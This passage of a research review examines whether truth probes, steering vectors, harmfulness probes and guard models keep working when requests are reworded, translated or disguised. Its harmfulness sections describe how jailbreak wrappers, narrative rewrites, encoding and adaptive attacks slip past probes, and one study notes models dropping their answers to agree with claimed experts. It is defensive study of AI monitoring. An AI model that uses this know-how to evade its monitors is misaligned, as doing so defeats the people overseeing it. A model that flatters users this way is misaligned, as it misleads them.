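To compare such different alterations on one scale, Haller and colleagues used perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to the model:

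perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(token | earlier tokens))

where N is the number of tokens. A model that gives every token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives every token 1/100 has a perplexity of 100. High perplexity stands in for text unlike the training data. The researchers could check this for OLMo, whose training data is public, and found that perplexity closely tracked how often a statement's word sequences occurred there.

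On the original True-False statements, all three methods had an AUROC of at least 0.96 with Llama 3.1 8B. AUROC fell as perplexity rose, with a slope of −0.64 for P(True) and slopes of −0.43 and −0.46 for the two activation probes. The neural-network probe's AUROC also fell on the other datasets, with slopes of −0.47 on TruthfulQA, −0.77 on OpenBookQA and −1.76 on MMLU. Across models, its slopes ranged from −0.07 for Gemma-3 4B to −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model.

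The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. Haller and colleagues call the slopes standardised, but a regression with one predictor can't have a slope below −1 if both variables are standardised in the usual way. They also report two different slopes, −1.76 and −0.53, for what appears to be the same model, probe and dataset.

AUROC started higher on MMLU questions that the model answered correctly, but it declined at least as steeply, so knowing the answer did not make the representation more robust. Robustness also varied by subject, and was high for statements about sociology and marketing but not for those about world history.

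Perplexity doesn't fully explain the decline, because translation made the probes perform worse without measurably raising perplexity. The study also leaves out ordinary paraphrase, which Haller and colleagues considered too hard to generate reliably. It therefore shows that odd spelling, odd word order and translation weaken the separation between true and false statements, but provides little evidence about what happens when a user simply rewords a question.

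### Retraining a probe or transferring it

Haller and colleagues trained a new probe on each altered version of the data, which tests whether the model still separates true from false at all. Most other studies train one probe on the original text and apply it to the altered text, which tests whether the model still separates them along the same direction.

Transferred and retrained probes can give opposite results on negated statements. Suppose true affirmative statements score +1 along some direction and false ones −1, but the scores are reversed for negated statements. A probe transferred from affirmative statements then gets every negated statement wrong, with an AUROC of 0, while a probe retrained on negated statements reaches 1.

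In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 onward, the probes classified new statements of the same kind almost perfectly. But on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes at layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. By contrast, the retrained probes in Haller and colleagues' study handled negation with no loss in performance.

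The probes on early layers had apparently learned a mixture of truth and grammar. At layer 7, a direction that reverses under negation explained about 38% of the truth-related variation, and a direction that ignores negation explained about 10%. By layer 12 each explained about 33%, and in later layers the second explained more. ITI chooses its heads by accuracy on one set of question-and-answer pairs, and that kind of accuracy would not have revealed the mixture in the early layers.

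A deployed probe or steering vector is fixed, so transfer is the more relevant test for it. Retraining sets a rough ceiling, because an old linear probe is unlikely to separate true from false in the altered text if a new one can't. The declines that Haller and colleagues found with retrained probes therefore suggest that fixed probes would also do worse, but good results from retrained probes would not have shown that fixed ones still work.

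### A direction that failed on reworded questions

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) reports the most severe failure under paraphrase. Zolfaghari trained two variants of each of five base models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters. The "honest" variant was trained on questions with correct answers, and the "dishonest" one on questions with plausible but wrong answers. Zolfaghari then used a linear probe to distinguish the activations of the two variants. The probe's direction separates two differently trained models, which differs from separating true from false statements within one model.

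The probe did this almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on TruthfulQA in every model. Before the fine-tuning, the best probes for separating correct from wrong answers reached only 0.72 to 0.84. Zolfaghari then applied the original direction to 106 reworded questions at each of three levels.

| Model | Synonyms | New sentence structure | Translated and back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.587 | 0.593 | 0.579 |
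| Gemma-2-9B | 0.552 | 0.554 | 0.548 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.529 | 0.530 | 0.524 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.553 | 0.562 | 0.544 |

Gemma-2-2B, which Zolfaghari trained three times, scored between 0.550 and 0.571. Every result was close to chance.

Two results cast doubt on Zolfaghari's conclusion that the direction depends on the surface wording of the questions. Swapping synonyms did as much damage as translating the question into another language and back, although it changes less of the question. The direction had also transferred to entirely different MMLU questions, on subjects such as chemistry and philosophy, with an AUROC above 0.99 in four of the five models, so replacing a few words with synonyms should not make it fail.

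A difference in set-up could explain both. Zolfaghari lost the original computing environment, and the fine-tuned variants in the paraphrase test may have been trained with different settings from those in the main experiments. The study also reports no AUROC for the 106 questions in their original wording, so it is unknown how much of the fall comes from rewording.

As a control, Zolfaghari trained two more variants on random data unrelated to honesty, and a probe could still tell them apart with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. Fine-tuning of any kind leaves a recognisable trace. The direction of this trace barely overlapped with the honesty direction, but a near-perfect score in such an experiment does not prove that a probe has found honesty.

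### Medical questions in four registers

In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) varied one factor at a time. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a collection of US medical exam questions, each with one correct and one wrong answer. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rewrite every pair in four registers: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, clinical-note shorthand, and casual internet style.

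They trained a linear probe on 400 of the questions in textbook style and tested it on the other 100 in all four registers. In textbook style, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.733 to 0.802 across the four models (2 to 8 billion parameters), with a mean of 0.775. The table shows the average drop in AUROC for each kind of change.

| Change from the training data | Mean drop in AUROC |
|---|---|
| New medical specialties | 0.031 |
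| New registers | 0.095 |
| Medical questions from MMLU | 0.12 |
| MedMCQA, an Indian exam collection | 0.21 |

Mishra and colleagues describe the truth direction as largely robust to register. That is fair in comparison with MedMCQA, but the probe's mean AUROC started at 0.775, only 0.275 above chance. The new registers removed about a third of that margin, and MedMCQA removed about three quarters. The size of the register drop also depends on how one picks the layer. Mishra and colleagues picked the best layer separately for each test set, which inflates the probe's scores, and other rules gave drops between 0.080 and 0.160.

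The finding does not seem to depend on one rewriter's style, since rewrites by a Gemini model also produced a drop of 0.079. On 84 unedited questions from real patients, the probe scored 0.695 with Qwen2.5-7B and 0.680 with Llama-3-8B, similar to its results on the artificial patient questions. It scored only 0.606 and 0.542 with the two smaller models.

Question format did not cause the probe's failure on MedMCQA. Rewriting 100 of the questions in the style of MedQA, with the answers unchanged, changed AUROC only from 0.561 to 0.559. Mishra and colleagues suspect that the way the exam's wrong answers were written caused the failure, but they reached this explanation only by ruling out others. They also noticed that the probe tended to reject correct sentences containing a negation.

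A fixed threshold may not work across registers, even where the ranking holds. For one model, the best threshold ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the register. A hospital that set its threshold on textbook questions could get very different error rates on clinical notes.

### Why the three studies disagree

The studies differ in what they measured, how they altered the text and where they read the activations.

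| | Haller and colleagues | Zolfaghari | Mishra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probe separates | True and false statements | Two fine-tuned variants | Correct and wrong medical answers |
| Alteration | Typos, word order, translation, negation | Synonyms, syntax, back-translation | Register |
| Probe trained on | The altered text | The original text | Textbook prose |
| Activation read at | Last token of the statement | All tokens, averaged | End of a fixed yes/no question |
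| AUROC before | 0.96 or more on True-False | 0.9997 or more | 0.73 to 0.80 |
| AUROC after | Falls as perplexity rises | 0.52 to 0.59 | 0.095 lower on average |

Haller and colleagues and Mishra and colleagues disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In the medical study, too, AUROC fell most in the registers with the highest perplexity. Clinical notes and casual posts had six to seven times the perplexity of the original questions. Mishra and colleagues consider a loss of about 0.10 small for such a large change, whereas Haller and colleagues emphasise the decline itself.

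Where the probe reads probably matters as well. In the medical study, every input ended with the same question, which asked whether the answer was medically correct. The last tokens were therefore identical in all registers, and the model could process the odd wording over those tokens before the probe read anything. Haller and colleagues instead read the last token of the altered statement itself. David and colleagues found that a typo's disturbance mostly fades within about ten tokens, which also favours reading later. No study has compared the two positions on the same reworded statements, so this explanation is still a guess.

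Zolfaghari's result concerns a trace that fine-tuning left in the model, so it is weak evidence about how ordinary models represent truth.

### General and specific truth directions

A truth direction can also fail because it was too narrow to begin with. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that a model has many truth directions, some of which work for nearly every kind of statement and others for only one. They tested Llama-3.3-70B on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. Probes trained on one kind transferred well to the others.

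The same probes failed when the prompt around the statement changed the social situation. In one dataset, users introduced themselves as experts and stated an answer, and the model sometimes abandoned its own answer to agree. In another, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement counted as a lie. AUROC was about 0.55 on both. The labels in the pretence test were reversed, so a probe that tracked only literal truth would have scored near 0. A score near 0.5 suggests that the prompt also disrupted the direction.

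A single probe trained on all the datasets together had AUROCs about as high as those of the specialised probes. So one direction can work across all the datasets, but training on plain statements doesn't find it. Mishra and colleagues found a smaller benefit from training on all four registers. This recovered 0.061 of AUROC on the non-textbook registers, but the probe did no better overall than one trained on patient language alone.

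Ying and colleagues also found a way to predict which probes transfer. Ordinary cosine similarity between two probe directions explained 56% of the variation in transfer. They replaced it with

cos(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

where a and b are the two directions and Σ is the covariance of the test activations. This version ignores dimensions in which the activations hardly vary, and it explained 98%. A developer could use it to compare a truth direction with one built from reworded text, although Ying and colleagues tested it across kinds of truth and not across wordings.

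### Added context and long conversations

Text placed before a statement can rotate its truth direction. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) had four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters write replies that supported or rejected a statement, with and without a relevant passage in the prompt. For each statement, they subtracted the false reply's activation from the true reply's, then measured the angle between the resulting vectors with and without the passage.

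In early layers, the two vectors were almost at right angles. They came closest to aligning in the middle layers, at about layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B, but never aligned completely. The angle was larger when the passage contradicted what the model had learned in training than when it agreed. In the two smaller models, irrelevant text usually rotated the vector at least as much as a relevant passage did, so a harmless wrapper could have the same effect.

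If the truth direction has rotated by 60 degrees, only half of the steering vector's length points along the new direction (cos 60° = 0.5), and beyond 90 degrees the vector pushes the model towards falsehood. Middle layers are therefore the safest place for a fixed vector. Adarsh and colleagues report angles from individual statements, which are noisy, so a direction averaged over many statements may rotate less.

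A truth direction can reverse during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a factuality probe on Gemma 3 27B using yes/no questions, then replayed scripted conversations to the model. In one of them, the model's character claims spiritual powers and finally calls itself a god. Afterwards, the probe still worked on general science questions, but it scored false answers as more factual than true ones on questions about the topic of the conversation.

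The model's answers had also changed during that conversation. Its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8% to 0%, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%. The probe may therefore have been tracking the role the model was playing. Stories that the prompt clearly presented as fiction had much less effect, which fits this reading. The smallest model tested, with 4 billion parameters, hardly changed.

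### Reading truth and steering towards it

Nearly all of this evidence comes from probes, and a direction that separates true from false statements well may still be a poor one to steer along. In the original ITI experiments, the probe's weights best separated true from false statements, but steering along them raised LLaMA-7B's combined score only from 30.5% to 34.8%. Steering along the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements raised it to 42.3%.

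Ying and colleagues found a similar gap when they steered Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions. They measured how much steering changed the log-probability of the correct answer relative to a wrong one. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which increases the odds of the correct answer by about 5%. The general direction, which detects truth well everywhere, lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small, and steering mostly strengthened answers the model already favoured. But the results suggest that the best direction for detecting falsehoods across many formats may be a poor choice for preventing them.

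In Ivanova's study, the English refusal direction barely detected harmful Bashkir requests, but adding it still prevented many harmful answers. So a drop in a truth probe's AUROC on reworded text does not show that ITI would fail on that text.

Several other studies also tried steering, with mixed results. Adarsh and colleagues report that steering along their truth vectors reliably flipped the models' outputs, but Zolfaghari got no clear result from 60 answers per setting, partly because strong steering often made the models repeat themselves endlessly. Lampinen and colleagues found that in some conversations, the same intervention changed the model's behaviour in opposite ways at different points. Context can also change a model's answers without steering. In *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), misleading context cut accuracy to 33.8% on questions that a model had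 answered correctly 30 times out of 30. A steered model may therefore give a false answer in a new context even if the vector works as well as it did in the old one.

Few studies directly test steered truthfulness on reworded or reformatted questions. Le and Le's attacks on ITI used questions about a model's persona. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) stress-tests ITI, but on behaviours such as refusal, hallucination and survival instinct. The nearest encouraging result comes from *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025), which tried to stop models from confusing believable conclusions with valid ones. Its vectors still worked on a small Llama model when the researchers reworded the instruction template, although the best steering strength varied. However, that task concerns logical validity, and the researchers reworded only the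 template. Paraphrasing TruthfulQA's 817 questions and scoring each version with and without ITI would fill the gap with little compute.

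## Probes that detect harmful requests from activations

A harmfulness probe works like the truth probes of the previous section, but is trained on requests labelled harmful or harmless. Developers use it to block requests, trigger steering, or choose which requests a slower and more accurate model should check. Whether it still works on reworded requests depends largely on what it learned from its training examples and how the developer set its threshold.

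### Training, threshold and cost

A developer builds a simple probe in four steps.

1. Collect requests labelled harmful or harmless.
2. Run the model on each request and record the activation h at a chosen layer, often at the last token of the user's message.
3. Fit weights w and an offset b so that σ(w · h + b) is close to 1 for harmful requests and close to 0 for harmless ones. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
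4. Choose a threshold using other requests.

The system can then score each new request before the model starts to reply, with little extra computation because it reuses the model's activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that a linear probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 54 billion for the model. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026), detection from activations added about 4 milliseconds per request.

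The right threshold depends on which errors matter most. Kramár and colleagues built probes for Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and chose the threshold that minimised a weighted error rate, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless questions about security. Other developers fix the false alarm rate, for example at 1%, by setting the threshold at the score that only 1% of harmless calibration requests exceed.

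That calibration set can easily be too small. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that a developer needs at least 59 independent harmless examples to be 95% confident that the true false positive rate is at most 5%. If the true rate were 5%, the chance that all 59 stay below the threshold would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. For a limit of 1%, the same formula gives 299 examples.

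### Harmless requests in harmful sentence frames

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested how well such probes generalise, using seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each probe on one collection of harmless requests and one of harmful requests. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out requests from the same two collections. They then applied the probes to collections not used in training. The table shows some of the results, in percent.

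| Model and harmful training set | Accuracy on training collections | Harmless requests passed (Dolly) | Harmful requests flagged (HarmBench) | Harmful requests flagged (AdvBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 89.8 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.2 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, BeaverTails | 99.5 | 86.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, BeaverTails | 99.6 | 84.0 | 30.5 | 43.4 |

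No probe in the study flagged even half of the requests in an unseen harmful collection. This is a severe failure, but the result comes from new requests from other sources, not rewordings of requests the probe had handled correctly.

The result also doesn't show whether the probes ranked the requests badly or only had the wrong threshold. Wang and colleagues report no AUROC, but an upper limit can be calculated from their figures for the Gemma probe in the table. It flagged 10.2% of the harmless requests and none of those from HarmBench, so every harmless request it flagged scored higher than every HarmBench request. The AUROC between the two sets therefore can't have been above 0.90, and it may have been far lower.

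A classifier that only counted words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100% on the original collections, and usually more than 95%. Harmful and harmless collections use such different language that a high score on them is no evidence that a probe recognises harm.

Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by having GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something harmless while keeping the sentence structure. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions. When GPT-4o reworded them to remove the original sentence patterns, most of the false alarms disappeared.

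| Model | AdvBench: harmless versions flagged (%) | After rewording (%) | HarmBench: harmless versions flagged (%) | After rewording (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 75.6 | 17.3 | 75.5 | 9.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.4 | 4.0 | 79.0 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 73.6 | 0.2 | 63.5 | 0.0 |

So the form of a request can trigger a false alarm by itself. Wang and colleagues reworded only the harmless versions, so the experiment does not show that rewording lets a harmful request escape detection. A harmful request might lose the part of its score that came from the sentence frame and still stay above the threshold because of its content. The harmless versions were also rather odd, because the instructions to GPT-4o asked for similar-sounding substitutes, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money". Rewording may have reduced false alarms partly by turning such phrases into normal English.

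Single words also caused false alarms. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless requests in XSTest, a test set of questions such as "How to kill a Python process". Yet three of the models classified at least 96.5% of the requests in four collections correctly when asked directly whether each was safe, which suggests that the probes did not reliably pick up the models' ability to recognise harm.

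### Comparing probes with text classifiers

Later studies suggest that probes detect more than vocabulary, though their advantage over text-only classifiers varies. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest itself, where harmful and harmless requests share the same alarming words. On kinds of request left out of training, the probes' AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of the best text-only classifier. On a second test set, the advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, so they were still responding partly to the appearance of harm.

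*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) tested harmful and harmless requests under rewording, persuasive framing and added wrappers, and compared 38 ways of reading activations across 15 models. At the last token of the request, trained probes did about as well as classifiers that used a sentence embedding (a vector from a separate small text model), so access to the large model's activations gave no clear advantage.

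Probes on the last template token before the reply did better. At the same false positive rate as the model's own refusals, they caught 44% of harmful requests, while the model refused 32%. But their scores closely followed each model's own decision to refuse. In some of the extra detections, the model had in fact refused, but in words missing from the researchers' phrase list. A probe at this position is therefore likely to miss the same disguised requests that the model answers.

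Varied training data reduces the failures on unseen collections but doesn't remove them. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 datasets, repeatedly training on all but one and testing on the one left out. For Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC fell from 0.996 in the usual test to 0.912, and across four models it fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points. This looks much milder than the collapse Wang and colleagues found, but they trained their probes on only two collections and measured accuracy at a fixed threshold instead of AUROC. In Fomin's data, a classifier could also identify a request's source dataset from its activations with 89% accuracy, so a probe can still learn to recognise sources instead of harm.

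### Ranking, calibration and threshold transfer

*Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) separately measured how changes of form affect a score's ranking, calibration and threshold. Suppose two harmful requests score 0.95 and 0.80 and two harmless ones score 0.20 and 0.05, with the threshold at 0.5. After rewording, the harmful requests score 0.60 and 0.45 and the harmless ones 0.15 and 0.05. Both harmful requests still rank above the harmless ones, but the one scoring 0.45 now falls below the threshold.

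- The ranking is still perfect, because both harmful requests outscore both harmless ones.
- Calibration is worse. A calibrated score is a probability, so about 45% of requests that score 0.45 should be harmful. If rewording lowers the scores of harmful requests in general, the true share is higher.
- The threshold no longer works, because one harmful request now scores below 0.5 and passes.

Thresholds often fail first, because a shift shared by all the scores leaves the ranking intact.

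Luo and colleagues used a probe that reads attention weights instead of activations. It adds three learned vectors to the system part of the prompt and measures each head's attention to them from the last token. An ensemble of decision trees turns these measurements into a score. Because the added vectors are always in the same place, a wrapper around the user's request doesn't change where the probe reads. Luo and colleagues trained the probe on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests from BeaverTails and tested it on altered versions of other BeaverTails requests, always altering both the harmful and the harmless ones. They also tested it on disguised requests from WildJailbreak.

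Calibration error, in the table below, is the average gap between the scores and the actual share of harmful requests, computed over groups of requests with similar scores. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged requests that are harmful, with recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Test set | AUROC | Calibration error | F1 at the original threshold | F1 with a new threshold |
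|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 0.985 | 0.045 | 0.925 | 0.937 |
| Reworded | 0.858 | 0.203 | 0.734 | 0.769 |
| Chinese | 0.802 | 0.247 | 0.731 | 0.719 |
| French | 0.778 | 0.232 | 0.688 | 0.749 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.850 | 0.366 | 0.559 | 0.664 |

Rewording alone lowered the AUROC, the probability of ranking a harmful request above a harmless one, from 0.985 to 0.858. Translating the requests into another language lowered it more. In a control that machine-translated the requests out of English and back, the AUROC was 0.987, so machine translation does not always lower the score.

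Luo and colleagues conclude from a larger drop in F1 than in AUROC that thresholds fail before rankings, but their data support this less strongly than their table suggests. The two measures have different scales, and F1 also depends on the share of test requests that are harmful. When they reweighted every test set to be half harmful, the best threshold from the original data gave one internal score an F1 of 0.790 on WildJailbreak, against 0.796 for the best possible threshold. Most of that score's apparent threshold failure on WildJailbreak therefore came from a different mix of harmful and harmless requests. Two other internal scores still had large gaps after the same correction; one, based on the refusal direction, reached 0.587 when 0.736 was possible. On the reworded and translated requests, the ranking got clearly worse, so moving the threshold could recover only part of the loss.

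It is easier to see when thresholds fail in studies that report false positive rates. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a probe with an AUROC of 0.933 flagged 1.8% of the harmless requests used for calibration but 26% of the harmless requests in a benchmark. Gao tested a probe that predicted whether an agent would obey a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output. The probe had an AUROC of 0.922, but it caught none of 38 cases at the threshold set for a 5% false positive rate. Two other monitors in the same test had false positive rates of 18.7% and 20.0% at thresholds set for 10%.

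The obvious fix is to reset the threshold on harmless requests in the new form, which requires no harmful examples. A threshold set on the old form can flag too many harmless requests or miss too many harmful ones. Luo and colleagues set one for a 1% false positive rate and got nearly the best possible recall on reworded requests. But harmless requests scored lower on WildJailbreak, so the same threshold caught only 3% of harmful requests there when 25% was possible. Resetting can also fail if the reference set of harmless requests contains harmful ones. When Shire and Kim made high-scoring harmful prompts 1% of the reference set, the probe flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

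The results also depend considerably on the classifier. Logistic regression and another linear method matched the decision trees on the original requests, with an AUROC of about 0.98, but averaged only 0.55 and 0.64 across the altered sets, compared with 0.75 for the trees. Since many harmfulness probes are linear, the figure of 0.858 for rewordings may overstate their performance. The AUROC of 0.228 for Japanese translations is too unreliable to use because the translation program made the requests unusually similar to one another, which may have reversed the ranking.

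### Encoding one class or both

A test must change harmful and harmless requests alike, because otherwise a detector can separate them by the change itself. When Luo and colleagues encoded only the harmful requests, with base64 or one of two letter-shifting ciphers, the probe's AUROC was 0.85 to 0.89. But a simple statistic on the mix of characters, which used no language model, separated the same requests with an AUROC of at least 0.997.

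Once both classes were encoded, the probe's AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.52, which is chance level. Four other model families gave the same result. A filter that had passed the one-sided test would actually be detecting encoded text, so it would also flag a programmer who pasted in harmless base64.

An encoded request is dangerous only if the model can decode it well enough to answer it. If the model can't, its activations may contain no sign of harm, but it can't give a harmful answer either.

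### Blocking the attacks that would have failed

A probe that recognises harmful intent may still miss the requests that lead to harmful answers. Luo and colleagues tested this with 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. They presented each request once in plain form and once inside one of five wrappers, such as role-play or a claim that the request was for research. Llama-3.1-8B answered them all, and Llama Guard 3 judged whether each answer was harmful.

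The wrappers raised the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer from 5% to 27%. They also made harmful requests harder for the probe to distinguish from harmless ones, lowering its AUROC from 0.936 to 0.803.

The researchers then compared the 27 successful attacks with the 73 that failed. The probe's AUROC for telling them apart was 0.220, so a successful attack scored higher than a failed one only 22% of the time. A filter based on this score therefore mostly blocked attacks that the model would have refused anyway.

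| Intended false positive rate | Actual rate | Failed attacks blocked | Successful attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.7% | 31 of 73 (42.5%) | 4 of 27 (14.8%) |
| 10% | 11.1% | 59 of 73 (80.8%) | 8 of 27 (29.6%) |

At the 5% setting, the filter blocked 35% of all the wrapped harmful requests but reduced the number of harmful answers only from 27 to 23, so a developer who reported only the 35% figure would overstate the protection by more than a factor of two. The filter still removed about 2.6 times as many successful attacks as random blocking with the same number of false alarms.

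A likely explanation is that, as with gated steering, a good disguise makes the model less likely to refuse a request and the probe less likely to flag it. This fits the link between probe scores and refusals that Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar found, but Luo and colleagues treat their own account of the mechanism as a hypothesis. The attention weights did contain information about success. When the researchers trained a classifier on them to tell successful attacks from failed ones, it reached an AUROC of 0.930, or 0.875 for a type of wrapper it had not seen.

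The main result depends on only 27 successes, and its 95% interval runs from 0.109 to 0.343. Two of the five wrappers produced 21 of the 27, so part of the effect comes from differences between wrappers. Adjusting for those differences gives an AUROC of 0.333, still below chance. No human checked the harm judgements. A second automated judge counted only 14 of the 27 answers as harmful, though the AUROC stayed at 0.220.

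The reversal is common but not universal. With Mistral, which complied with 68% of the harmful requests even without a wrapper, the same score had an AUROC of 0.491, close to chance. Luo and colleagues also tried seven stronger attacks on Llama, including automated searches for a prompt that works, and the pooled AUROC was 0.313. When each attack was analyzed separately under each judge, six of the fourteen results were clearly below chance and none was clearly above it.

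### Reading a few tokens later

Some sensitivity to form comes from reading a single token. The typing errors that lowered the recall of David and colleagues' probe by 12 points were mostly near the end of the message, close to where the probe read. David and colleagues appended a fixed text of about 30 tokens to the message, read the activation at the end of that text, and then removed the text so that it could not affect the reply. With a probe retrained for the new position, the same errors lowered recall by only 0.6 points. Training the original probe on misspelt messages instead reduced the loss to 3.7 points.

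David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, studied what the appended text should contain. On datasets left out of training, asking the model to classify the message raised AUROC by up to about 4 points. For ranking, the meaningless labels A and B worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign". Asking for a classification may be a way to use, with little extra compute, the ability that Wang and colleagues saw when they asked models directly. The text needs testing, however, because an instruction merely to read the message carefully lowered the AUROC on one dataset from 83 to 63 points out of 100. Neither study tested whether appended text helps with full paraphrases.

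Probes can also combine scores from many tokens. In David and colleagues' tests, probes that did this lost at most half a point when there were errors near the end of the message. When every second word contained a typo, a probe that averaged the outputs of a small neural network over all tokens lost 16.8 points, while probes that gave more weight to the most informative tokens lost about 4.

### Google's probes for Gemini

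Kramár and colleagues faced a similar choice with very long inputs. A user can put a harmful request inside hundreds of thousands of tokens of computer code. Averaging the token scores hides such a request. If 1,000 tokens score +9 and the other 99,000 score −1, the average is −0.9 and the system doesn't flag the input. Taking the highest score finds the request, but every additional harmless token is another chance of a false alarm.

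They compared several probe designs. An attention probe learns which tokens should count most in a weighted average. MultiMax adds up the highest score from each of several learned scoring functions. The design they selected for further experiments computes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and takes the highest of these averages. Their training data contained short requests and conversations of several turns, but no long inputs or jailbreaks. All figures in the table are percentages.

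| Method | Attacks in long inputs missed | Harmless long inputs flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | New narrative disguises missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.1 | 0.5 | 63.3 | 70.5 | 47.6 |
| Attention probe | 87.9 | 0.0 | 35.9 | 2.4 | 43.4 |
| MultiMax | 0.4 | 7.8 | 30.5 | 5.2 | 44.8 |
| Highest ten-token average | 3.0 | 1.2 | 26.3 | 2.4 | 42.5 |
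| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 6.1 | 0.7 | 13.5 | 8.7 | 20.7 |

The selected design largely solved the problem of long inputs. An attention probe could also handle long inputs if its training data included them, but training then cost 22 times as much. Better designs also helped with known jailbreaks, such as adding a fixed string to the request.

They helped much less when the harmful request was part of a story. For the last column, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each attack as a narrative, and a second check confirmed that the narrative still led to a harmful answer. The selected probe missed 42.5% of these, only about five percentage points fewer than the simplest probe. It also missed about a quarter of the attacks spread over several turns. Gemini 2.5 Flash did clearly better on both but cost much more.

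The probe can decide the clear cases and pass the uncertain ones, about 8% of requests, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination had a lower overall error rate than either method alone and cost about a fiftieth as much as using Flash for everything, though the error bars were wide. It can't help when the probe confidently scores a disguised request as harmless, because the probe doesn't pass that request to Flash.

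Kramár and colleagues did not test plain rewordings or translations of the same requests, so their results give no flip rate for either. They also state that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* tested a different probe, which blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful requests but none of 300 prompts from an adaptive attack.

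## Guard models that classify text

A guard model does much the same job as a harmfulness probe but works from text alone, so a developer can put one guard in front of many different models. However, the guard has to classify the words as written, because it has no access to the protected model's internal representation of them.

### What a guard reads and how it reaches a verdict

Most guards are language models fine-tuned to label text as safe or unsafe. The score comes from the probabilities of the two labels, and the threshold is usually 0.5.

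A guard that judges replies often receives the request too, with an instruction to judge only the reply. The request can still affect the score. Pinneri and Louizos tested Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B on hand-written refusals to various prompts. The refusal "Hmm, let's talk about something else!" had an average safety score of 0.976, but on at least one prompt its score differed by 0.99 from that of a standard refusal, although both replies were harmless.

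An agent is a model that carries out tasks with software tools, and its guard checks each action before the agent takes it. If a user asks an agent to pay a bill, the guard receives the request, a log of what the agent has read and done, and the proposed bank transfer. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026), most of the guards judge whether the request is malicious, whether a third party is attacking the agent, and whether the action is harmful. These judgements combine into a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, and the system blocks the action if the score is 0.5 or higher.

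Users and attackers can reword a request directly. They can change the wording of a reply only by influencing the model that writes it.

### Rewording the reply

Pinneri and Louizos tested six open guards from three families: Llama Guard, IBM's Granite Guardian and Google's ShieldGemma. They used a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, to answer prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements about minority groups. The same model then reworded each answer and discarded rewordings that it classified as having a different meaning.

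The researchers grouped the original replies by safety score: confidently unsafe (0.25 or below), confidently safe (0.75 or above) and ambiguous (anything in between). The table shows the percentage of replies for which at least one rewording changed the verdict.

| Guard | Confidently unsafe | Ambiguous | Confidently safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.00 | 76.92 | 0.80 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.00 | 83.33 | 0.25 |
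| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 35.71 | 48.58 | 0.77 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60.00 | 23.55 | 0.06 |
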